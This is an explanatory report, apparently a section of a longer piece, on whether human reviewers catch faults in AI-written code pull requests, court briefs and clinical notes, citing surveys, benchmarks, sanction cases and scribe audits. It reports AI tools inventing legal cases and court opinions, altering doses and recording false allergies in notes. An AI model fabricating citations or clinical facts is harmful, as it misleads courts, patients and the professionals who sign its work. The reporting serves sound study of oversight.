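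The two ways of counting measure different things. Reviewers apparently treat a typical contributor's AI-written code much like anyone else's, so there is little sign of special leniency towards AI. But users run all the code, including the prolific contributor's, so the gap does affect them.

The gap is much wider for the most prolific accounts. Bodkin and colleagues set aside 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which they call fleet operators. The share of these accounts' pull requests reviewed by a person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among projects active throughout, the share was about 40%, so part of the drop came from changes in which projects were sampled. The researchers selected these accounts by volume, regardless of signs of AI use, and some may run routine updates that hardly need review.

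By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Bodkin and colleagues take the decline as a sign of reduced attention, but longer changes would also lower the rate. If a pull request doubles in length and the reviewer still makes three comments, the rate halves. She may have read all of it, though she probably gave each line less thought.

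These comparisons also depend on detecting AI use. The researchers found traces of it in 17% of pull requests, which they treat as a minimum because many programmers use AI without leaving a trace. Some of the code counted as human-written was therefore AI-written, so the two groups may look more alike than they are.

Duma and colleagues report a bleaker result: most AI-generated pull requests in AIDev received no review. However, Bodkin and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, while AIDev also includes ones that nobody accepted. Merging a pull request without review can put faulty code into use, but ignoring one does not, and it takes up no reviewer's time.

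### Reviewers who report stricter checks

Most reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard than human-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same survey, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

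Of the respondents, 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving AI-written code, and 11.3% said they needed less. The table shows some of the differences. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does.

| What respondents said they would usually do | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Block a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
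| Approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve once they have reasoned through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Accept refactoring that passes its tests, without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

A reviewer who blocks a change because she can't rule out a fault applies a stricter standard than one who approves it with a note. She also scrutinizes the code more closely if she reasons through the critical cases herself instead of relying on tests, particularly when an AI also wrote the tests. Several respondents complained that generated tests look thorough but check very little.

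Of the 239 respondents, 200 also described a specific practice they had adopted or dropped since AI-written pull requests became common, and 62.5% of those 200 described more active checking. One respondent used to glance over routine code and new tests, but now reads them with "maximum scrutiny". Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions to AI-written and human-written code before starting a review.

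These answers reflect good intentions as much as behavior. People who review code know how a conscientious reviewer is supposed to answer. Also, 77.8% of the same respondents said they now had more pull requests to review, so even those who mean to reason through every critical case may run out of time. The question about accepting changes without further explanation also differed slightly between the two versions, and the AI version always came second, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences in answers as upper limits.

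The survey results are compatible with the rising approvals, since a reviewer may be stricter with AI code than with a colleague's and still less strict with it than she was a year ago. Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents through AIDev, so a few may have been among the 400 reviewers whose approvals Yu and colleagues tracked. Respondents who had reviewed more AI code showed a slightly smaller gap between their trust in it and their trust in human-written code, which is consistent with habituation. But the correlation was only −0.13, and it wasn't significant when the researchers compared groups with different amounts of experience.

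Other studies give some support to the reports of strictness. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code, according to Rahman and colleagues. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. This could be because projects became stricter with these contributors or because the code they sent got worse.

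Written standards have also risen. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Most of the policies allow AI assistance, but 74% require a person to be involved and 51% require authors to disclose that they used AI.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Telling them that an AI had written it made no clear difference, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. If AI encourages people to submit larger and more complicated changes, reviewers could become worse at spotting faults even when they try to be stricter.

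### What gets through

Less review would do little harm if AI-written code rarely contained problems worth catching. Cognition, which sells the Devin coding agent, created a benchmark to see how close AI models are to that point. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the original version, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) wrote tasks based on their own code. They also defined what they would merge, considering whether a change worked, its tests, its style and whether it stayed within its scope.

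Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder second version of the benchmark in October. A change scores zero if it fails any blocking requirement, and otherwise gets a weighted score on a list of criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

The average score probably understates the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5%, so if no change can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of its changes met every blocking requirement and at most 54.5% failed one or more. The share that failed is probably lower than 54.5%, because few of the changes that passed would be perfect on every criterion. For example, if the changes that passed scored 80% on average, they made up about 57% of the total.

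These tasks are meant to be difficult, and AI surely does better on routine changes. Even so, a reviewer who approves a large AI-written change without reading it is taking a real risk.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the obvious signs of trouble didn't increase. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo bad changes, declined slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. The researchers reasonably conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse.

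Even at a steady rate, though, 3.1 times as many pull requests would put about three times as many faulty ones into use.

Reverts also miss many problems, because someone has to notice a problem before reverting the code, and fewer people now read it. A security flaw can remain in a program for years without breaking anything, until an attacker finds it. Duplicated or needlessly complicated code can work correctly and still slow later changes.

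Programmers also undo a faulty change only when that is the easiest remedy. Once other code depends on the change, removing it would break that code, so they repair it instead, and AI has made repairs quick to write. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones that review had missed. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

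The study measured what share of each developer's pull requests were reverts. This shows how often that developer undid a change, but not how often somebody had to undo that developer's changes. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but we can't tell from this whether the AI-written changes lasted.

Studies that measure outcomes other than reverts have mixed results. He and colleagues cite two that found drawbacks to AI-written code. In the first, which some of them wrote, open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. In the second, Popescu and colleagues found that programmers rework code by AI agents more than other code. But when Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI's help, they found that it was no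 harder to maintain than code written without it.

Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants wrote code with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The assistant was far weaker than current models, so the code may be better now. The misplaced confidence is more worrying for review, because an author who is sure of her code gives the reviewer no hint about where to look. Reviewers say they are wary of changes to security-sensitive code. Only 5.4% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would readily accept an AI-written change to such code without more explanation, and only slightly more, 8.4%, said so of a human-written change.

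Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, which found that lower participation in code review predicted more defects after release. If this still holds, a company that lets a third of its changes through without a human reader should see more defects. But the projects in that study had no AI reviewers, and a good one may catch much of what a tired person would miss. The figures from He and colleagues show how many pull requests AI reviewers covered, not how many defects those reviewers found.

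Much of the additional code may reach users slowly or not at all. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Commits, the sets of changes that programmers save as they work, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

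Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between growth in code and growth in releases to human bottlenecks, the steps between writing code and releasing it that still depend on people. Review is an obvious candidate, though they didn't single it out. If reviewers approved everything, releases should have grown more in line with code, so the gap is weak evidence that people are still holding code back. It is weak because deciding what to build and persuading customers to want it also take time. The number of apps grew without a matching rise in downloads, which may have as much to do with demand as with quality.

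A release can also contain any number of changes. If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, each release contains about 2.2 times as many commits as before. Some of that increase may come from agents saving their work in smaller pieces. But if commits are the same size as before, a team that still spends two days testing each release gives each change less than half the testing time it used to get.

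## Do courts and law firms let more unchecked work through?

Lawyers have an unusually clear written standard for checking their work. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Judges expect that inquiry to include looking up the cited cases, whether a person or an AI drafted the filing. Yet since 2023 lawyers have kept filing briefs that cite nonexistent cases, so some firms must be accepting work well below that standard.

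A lawyer's brief normally gets two reviews, because the lawyer who signs it should check it before filing, and the judge and the opposing side read it afterwards. Briefs from people who represent themselves get only the second review. If a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, the firm has let an error through even if the judge spots it, but the court has let it through only if the judge relies on the case.

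### Stricter rules, uneven penalties

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had made up. When the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Some penalties since then have been much larger. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, puts the highest total for American lawyers at $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each.

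Some courts have also added rules. In 2023, the Texas federal judge Brantley Starr ordered that filings either be free of AI or be checked by a human against print volumes or traditional databases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*. Florida's supreme court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but rejected it.

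Most penalties are far smaller than the ones that make the news. Vaquill counted 587 American cases involving a lawyer, of which only 158 had a fine or fee award, with a median of $3,000, and 116 had a professional sanction. In August 2026, federal judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) gave a lawyer only a warning because he understood how serious his mistake was.

A lawyer who signs a brief is already promising to have checked it, so it isn't clear how much a certificate adds. The experiments on accountability also give little reason to expect a second promise to make a careless person check. An order from a federal court in Montana looks more useful. It required a man representing himself to file a paper copy of every authority he cited, which he couldn't do for a case that didn't exist.

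### Counting the cases that courts catch

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about material made up by AI in April 2025. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most of the decisions involve fake citations.

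| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 149 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure comes from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) and the last from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The United States accounted for 1,492 of the cases on 10 October, partly because its court records are easier to search. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

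Of the American cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The self-represented cases provide little evidence about whether law firms have lowered their standards, because no firm approved those filings.

The table exaggerates the growth because Charlotin keeps adding older decisions as he finds them. Counting cases by quarter shows a decline during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. That total of 1,390 leaves about 944 cases from all earlier years. So 2025 averaged at most 236 cases a quarter, well below even the third quarter of 2026.

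The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Courts can also take months to rule, so some of the decline in 2026 may reflect briefs that lawyers wrote in 2025. In one Kansas case, lawyers filed the faulty briefs in July 2025 and the judge ruled on sanctions in February 2026.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. But lawyers may also be checking more, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation they see. Of these explanations, only more checking would mean that the standard applied in practice had risen.

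### The missing denominator

A count of cases isn't an error rate. The number that reaches the database is roughly the product of four things:

cases counted = filings × share written with AI × share of those with invented material × share of those that a court notices and discusses

Even if lawyers checked as carefully as before, the count would rise if any of the other factors rose enough. The second factor has risen. Shah and Levy ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, as The Decoder reports in *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. It flagged one in 800 of those filed before 2023. The table shows the later figures alongside Vaquill's count of American cases involving a lawyer.

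| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints with AI text | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 18.0% (early in the year) |
| Cases involving a lawyer | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 (to mid-October) |

The share of complaints with AI text and the number of cases both grew 3.5 times from 2023 to 2024. In 2025, the share tripled, while the number of cases grew nearly fifteenfold. If the complaints were representative of all filings, the number of cases relative to AI use would have risen about fivefold in a year.

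Better detection could account for much of the jump, although lawyers could also have become that much more careless. Charlotin began collecting cases in 2025, and other people started sending him new ones. By then, judges had seen two years of headlines and knew what to look for.

The comparison is also rough. Complaints usually cite few cases, and invented cases tend to appear in later briefs, where lawyers may use AI more or less often than in complaints. The detector doesn't show whether anyone checked the text. If the 800 complaints from 2023 onwards were spread evenly over the four years, the 1.0% for 2023 was two documents.

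The share of AI-written drafts with invented material is uncertain too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive models from the free version of ChatGPT. Early models invented or mismatched about 25% of their case citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was back up to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If each citation in a brief has a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation. At 1.23%, the chance is about 22%.

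These results don't necessarily contradict Charlotin's explanation for the decline in 2026, because Liu and colleagues tested free models without special legal tools, and the newest of those models is now a year old. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. So checking a document can take as much work as before, or more, even if a smaller share of its citations are wrong.

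### When each lawyer relies on another

The court orders often show why lawyers missed the errors, which the count can't. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at Ellis George used AI to prepare an outline for a brief. He sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who were working on the same side, without telling them where the research came from. They put it into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations, according to Legal IT Insider's *Three ChatGPT cases in May see US lawyers in hot water*.

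Judge Wilner, the special master handling the dispute, questioned K&L Gates about part of the research. The lawyers removed the passages he had asked about and, without mentioning AI, sent a revised brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Wilner fined the two firms $31,000 and suggested that the second submission may have been their worst failure.

The first failure is easy to understand, because lawyers often build on research from colleagues they trust. The K&L Gates lawyers presumably treated the outline as already checked, when it was an unchecked first draft. They no longer had that excuse when they revised the brief, because by then they knew the research was unreliable, yet they fixed only the part the judge had pointed to.

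The Kansas case shows the same reliance in more detail. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. One had used AI to research and draft most of the text during a family medical crisis and hadn't verified the results. A second had drafted some sections. The lead attorney never looked at the documents before they were filed.

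The local lawyer received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full, but "none of the quotes or citations drew [his] attention", so he relied on the drafters. One citation was to a Kansas case that does not exist, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. The docket number given for it belonged to a Social Security appeal that the judge now reading the brief had decided.

Lawyers from outside a state usually need a local lawyer to appear with them, which gives a brief another reader at little extra effort. But a local lawyer who gets a brief on its due date can hardly look up every case in it, and that was presumably true before AI. As with Deloitte's invented references, the drafts may have changed more than the reviewing did. If so, the standard local lawyers applied in practice was already low, and AI made that visible.

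Courts disagree about how much to blame the local lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) reports that the judge in *Couvrette* ordered the local lawyer to pay $14,205.66 for not meaningfully supervising his out-of-state colleague. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Although the duty was the same in both cases, a local lawyer who reads about the second may conclude that he can keep signing briefs that arrive too late to check.

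Adding a reviewer can introduce errors. At the firm Butler Snow, a lawyer drafted a motion and sent it to a partner, who used ChatGPT to revise it and inserted false citations. Two more lawyers appeared on the motion as co-counsel but had no part in preparing it. Nobody reviewed the citations because the partner's revision was the last check.

Assigning the checks to specific people doesn't always work either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had assigned the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. After the other side found fabricated quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

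### Can the other side catch it?

Unlike most reviewers of AI work, opposing lawyers have a strong reason to find errors in a brief. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, they reported the fabrications within five days, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's order. In the Kansas case, the opposing side included a table of the false citations with its reply.

But this check can fail too. In June 2026, a federal court in Mississippi dealt with false citations from both sides of a dispute between a Louisiana lawyer and the city of Aberdeen over his fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer and a local one, so all four lawyers could have checked their own side's briefs, and each pair had a motive to check the other's.

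A Pennsylvania case gives a rare hint of how much opposing lawyers miss. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion where the authorities didn't support the argument, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The judge waited until the other side had replied before issuing an order about them. Its lawyers flagged one false quotation, so a judge who relied on them would have learned about only one of the eight problems. The lawyers may have noticed others and thought them not worth mentioning, and a single motion can't establish a rate.

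### Errors in the courts' own orders

Judges sometimes let false citations through as well. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court vacated a trial judge's order siding with someone who seemed to have relied on fake AI-generated cases. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) reports that this appears to be the first known ruling of its kind. An invented authority had passed both reviews and helped decide a dispute.

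AI errors have also started inside judges' offices. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern and a law clerk had used AI, and that their offices had released the drafts before the usual review. By their accounts, the problem was a missed review rather than gradually more lenient reviewing. Charlotin also lists an Indian case in which a judge used AI.

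These cases are alarming but few, and judges don't publish how many faulty drafts their staff catch. The evidence that courts have more to read is better. Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers filed about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades, and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. By the second quarter of 2025, these plaintiffs generated 158% more docket entries in the first 180 days of their cases than the average before AI. Entries per case also rose by 23% where the parties had lawyers.

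Yet cases took about as long as before and ended in much the same ways. Judges and their staff may have worked longer hours or read each filing less closely, or many of the extra filings may have needed only a glance. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured how long cases lasted, not how long anyone spent reading. The similar share of wins and losses is somewhat reassuring, but that share could stay steady even if courts decided more cases wrongly.

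But some of the people behind the extra filings have real claims and could never have afforded a lawyer. Accepting their clumsy drafts and having the court look up the law may be a sensible way to improve access to justice, even though it lets in more unchecked work.

### Which citation errors can AI find?

If reviewers don't have time to check citations, software might do it for them. Liu and colleagues built a test, LePhantomCite, to measure how well AI can check them. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used language models, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a real case decided, and most of them are wrong.

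For each of the test's five kinds of error, the table shows the share GPT-5 found when it could search a free legal database and the web. The earlier results come from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and the later ones from their paper.

| Error | What is wrong | Earlier results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | There is no such case | 100% | Over 80% |
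| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% | Over 80% |
| Wrong page reference | The cited page doesn't support the point | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words aren't in the case | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Misrepresentation | The case doesn't support the claim | 84.0% | 83.2% |

GPT-5 did worst on page references mainly because it lacked the information. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and free databases may not have them. A fifth of the opinions the AI systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A human checker without a paid subscription would have the same problem, so a better model alone won't solve it.

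GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted or confirmed error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code, a coding agent running the newer model Opus 4.8. But Claude Code found only 62.8% of the errors, while GPT-5 found 84.4%. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20.

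The newer system was better overall but missed more. This may partly be because it applied a more lenient standard, since it flagged far fewer passages. The better choice depends on who reads the flags. A lawyer with a free afternoon can work through 120 false alarms, but a clerk with a stack of briefs may start to ignore the flags. Stronger models have since come out and may well do better on both misses and false alarms.

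Real briefs are in some ways harder to check than the test excerpts. The excerpts had a median of two citations each, but the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. Even on short excerpts, GPT-5 ran out of its allotted steps 29.5% of the time. Errors would also be rarer in most real briefs than in the test, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

The checker found more than ten mistakes that nobody had planted, such as a misspelled name or a wrong volume number. Human lawyers had made them before AI, and the mistakes had apparently remained in briefs to federal appeals courts. Even careful firms never checked every detail, though a misspelled name does much less harm than an invented case.

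### Checking what is easy to check

The simplest check is whether a cited case exists. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers a free tool that looks up a citation among more than 18 million. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that this catches fake cases but not real cases described wrongly in a brief. Somebody has to read the cases to catch those errors. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a case usually takes a paid service, and only a lawyer who knows the client can tell that a brief is missing its best argument.

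In the Kansas case, the judge's list of problems in the main brief has eleven entries. Only one, *Hockett*, was an invented case, and another was a real case with the wrong reference. Most of the rest were false quotations from real cases, or real cases that didn't support the argument. A lookup tool would have flagged only the first two.

The errors that courts catch look quite different. Of 50 decisions from January 2026 listed on Charlotin's page, 47 involved at least one invented authority, and the other three involved only misquoted, misstated or outdated ones. Misstated cases are probably underrepresented, because a judge can discover an invented case in a minute but may need an hour of reading to discover a misstated one. AI may also invent cases more often than it misstates them. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that one federal appeals court has already observed that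 the problem often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

Lookup tools could make this worse if they replace reading. Suppose a firm's drafts contain ten invented cases and ten real cases that don't support the argument. A lawyer who tries to read every cited case will catch all ten invented ones, because there is nothing to read, and perhaps eight of the others, so she misses two errors. If she uses a lookup tool instead of reading, she still catches the invented cases but misses all ten of the others.

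For a lawyer who never read the cases, the same tool cuts the errors from 20 to ten. The benefit therefore depends on what each lawyer did before, which courts don't know. In both firms, every citation would now lead to a real case, and Charlotin's count would include almost none of the ten errors that remain.

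## Do clinicians sign AI-drafted notes and messages without catching the errors?

Doctors do sign and send AI drafts with errors in them, and in the best-known experiment they missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. It is much less clear whether they let through more errors than they used to make themselves, or whether they check less the longer they use the software. Unlike a legal brief, which an opponent has every reason to search for mistakes, a clinical note usually has one reviewer, the doctor who signs it. Its next reader may be a colleague who relies on it to treat the patient.

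### From the visit to the signed note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ambient scribe works. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript that marks who said what. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes drawing on the patient's existing record. The clinician reads, edits and approves the draft, which then enters the record.

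Each step can add errors. Speech recognition often drops or mishears "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. One system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The language model then has to choose what to leave out, which takes clinical judgment. It also can't include what nobody says, such as a swelling the doctor sees but doesn't mention.

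Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note "still reads coherently". A doctor can catch a false statement by noticing that it doesn't match the visit, but to catch an omission she has to remember the visit and work out what is missing, perhaps after seeing a dozen other patients. Medical Economics (2026) mentions anecdotal reports of clinicians who do not recognize their own notes, and a doctor who can't recognize a note is unlikely to notice a gap in it.

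Software also misses many omissions. The most sensitive method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* has a model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. It caught 36.9% of the notes with a planted omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

### How many drafts contain errors?

About one in three draft notes contained a serious error when Fox, Markham and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes (*One note in three*, 2026). The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 consultations. Some of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, some were American, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves.

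An AI model searched every note for errors twelve times. It proposed 13,678 and classed 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes. The study therefore counts a discrepancy as an error only if it matters and is hard to dispute.

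One scribe halved a dose of paracetamol. The same scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That entry could lead a later doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

The scribes had no patient records to consult, so they sometimes made up a name, a sex or a date that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding those errors lowers the share to 24.8%. But the strict instructions probably made the count too low. Two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed a sample of 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them genuine.

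The result also depends heavily on how strict the checker is about what counts as an error. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict procedure found at least one error in 27.8%. When Fox and colleagues instructed one of the same models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found at least one in 96.5%. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in their main count, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. This is partly because a model instructed to reject suspected errors can usually generate a reason why a missing fact didn't belong in the note.

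Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence than per note. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences were left out of the notes. At that rate of invention, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invention, assuming each sentence's risk is independent. The researchers rated 44% of the inventions as potentially causing major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

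Doctors who assess their own drafts report fewer serious problems. Medical Economics describes an evaluation of 356 notes from 31 physicians. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%, but considered 94.7% free of significant errors. These results are reassuring only to the extent that the physicians noticed the errors.

### Are the drafts worse than the notes doctors write?

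Unlike Fox and colleagues, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, compared AI scribes' notes with clinicians' notes, in the Annals of Internal Medicine. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

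The clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes' in all five cases. The gap was widest in the back pain case, which had background noise. Clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 in that case, and the scribes averaged 20.3. But the clinicians were writing for a study, without other patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual.

Studies that used clinicians' everyday notes had different results. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared unedited AI drafts with handwritten notes from 49 visits at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. The AI draft was better in 48 visits and tied in one, and clinically significant errors were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes from an outpatient clinic scored slightly higher overall than clinicians' notes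 of the same appointments, but slightly lower on accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's evaluation that found invented content more often in the company's own notes than in physicians' notes.

| Comparison | AI drafts | Clinicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated visit with background noise, score out of 50 | 20.3 | 43.8 |
| South African hospital, score out of 5 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Outpatient clinic, score out of 40 | 37.1 | 34.6 |
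| Company's own evaluation, notes with invented content | 31% | 20% |

The results vary at least as much with the human notes used for comparison as with the AI scribes. A scribe's note can easily be better than a few hurried lines on paper and still be worse than one a clinician had time to write carefully.

Long before AI, doctors were also signing text they hadn't written for the occasion. Electronic records let them copy an old note into a new one, and 2010 research cited by Fox and colleagues found 54% to 78% duplication between successive hospital notes. A copied sentence may no longer be true at the next visit. Records also left out information. In a study of nurses cited by O'Kane and colleagues, half of the patient problems that came up in conversation went undocumented. One in four adults in a survey in England had found mistakes or gaps in their medical records, according to Pharmacy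 Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*.

So the standard that clinical notes met in practice was already well below the written one. A doctor who used to copy last month's note and now signs a new AI draft may have a better record even if she reads no more carefully. But several studies in the review by O'Kane and colleagues found that notes got longer with a scribe, which gives her more to check.

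### What doctors catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. They asked 20 primary care doctors to edit and "send" AI replies to 18 fictitious patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the replies contained a serious error. One got the name of a medicine wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

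In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty replies, and each error got past at least 13 doctors. Five noticed the error involving a child, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

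Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per message must have edited something else and left the error in. A hospital that counted edited messages as checked would have counted these faulty replies as checked.

Biro and colleagues had no control group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so their experiment shows that review let most of the errors through, but not how many of them the doctors would have made without AI. A doctor who hadn't heard that the vaccination advice had changed would have given the old advice anyway, and one who didn't think of a blood clot when reading the draft might not have thought of it when reading the patient's message. The experiment was also a simulation, so nobody's health depended on the answers.

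The researchers suggest that automation complacency contributed to the missed errors, because most of the drafts were fine. But errors weren't rare in the experiment. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, and the researchers didn't vary that share. If errors are less common in real drafts, doctors might miss an even larger share of them.

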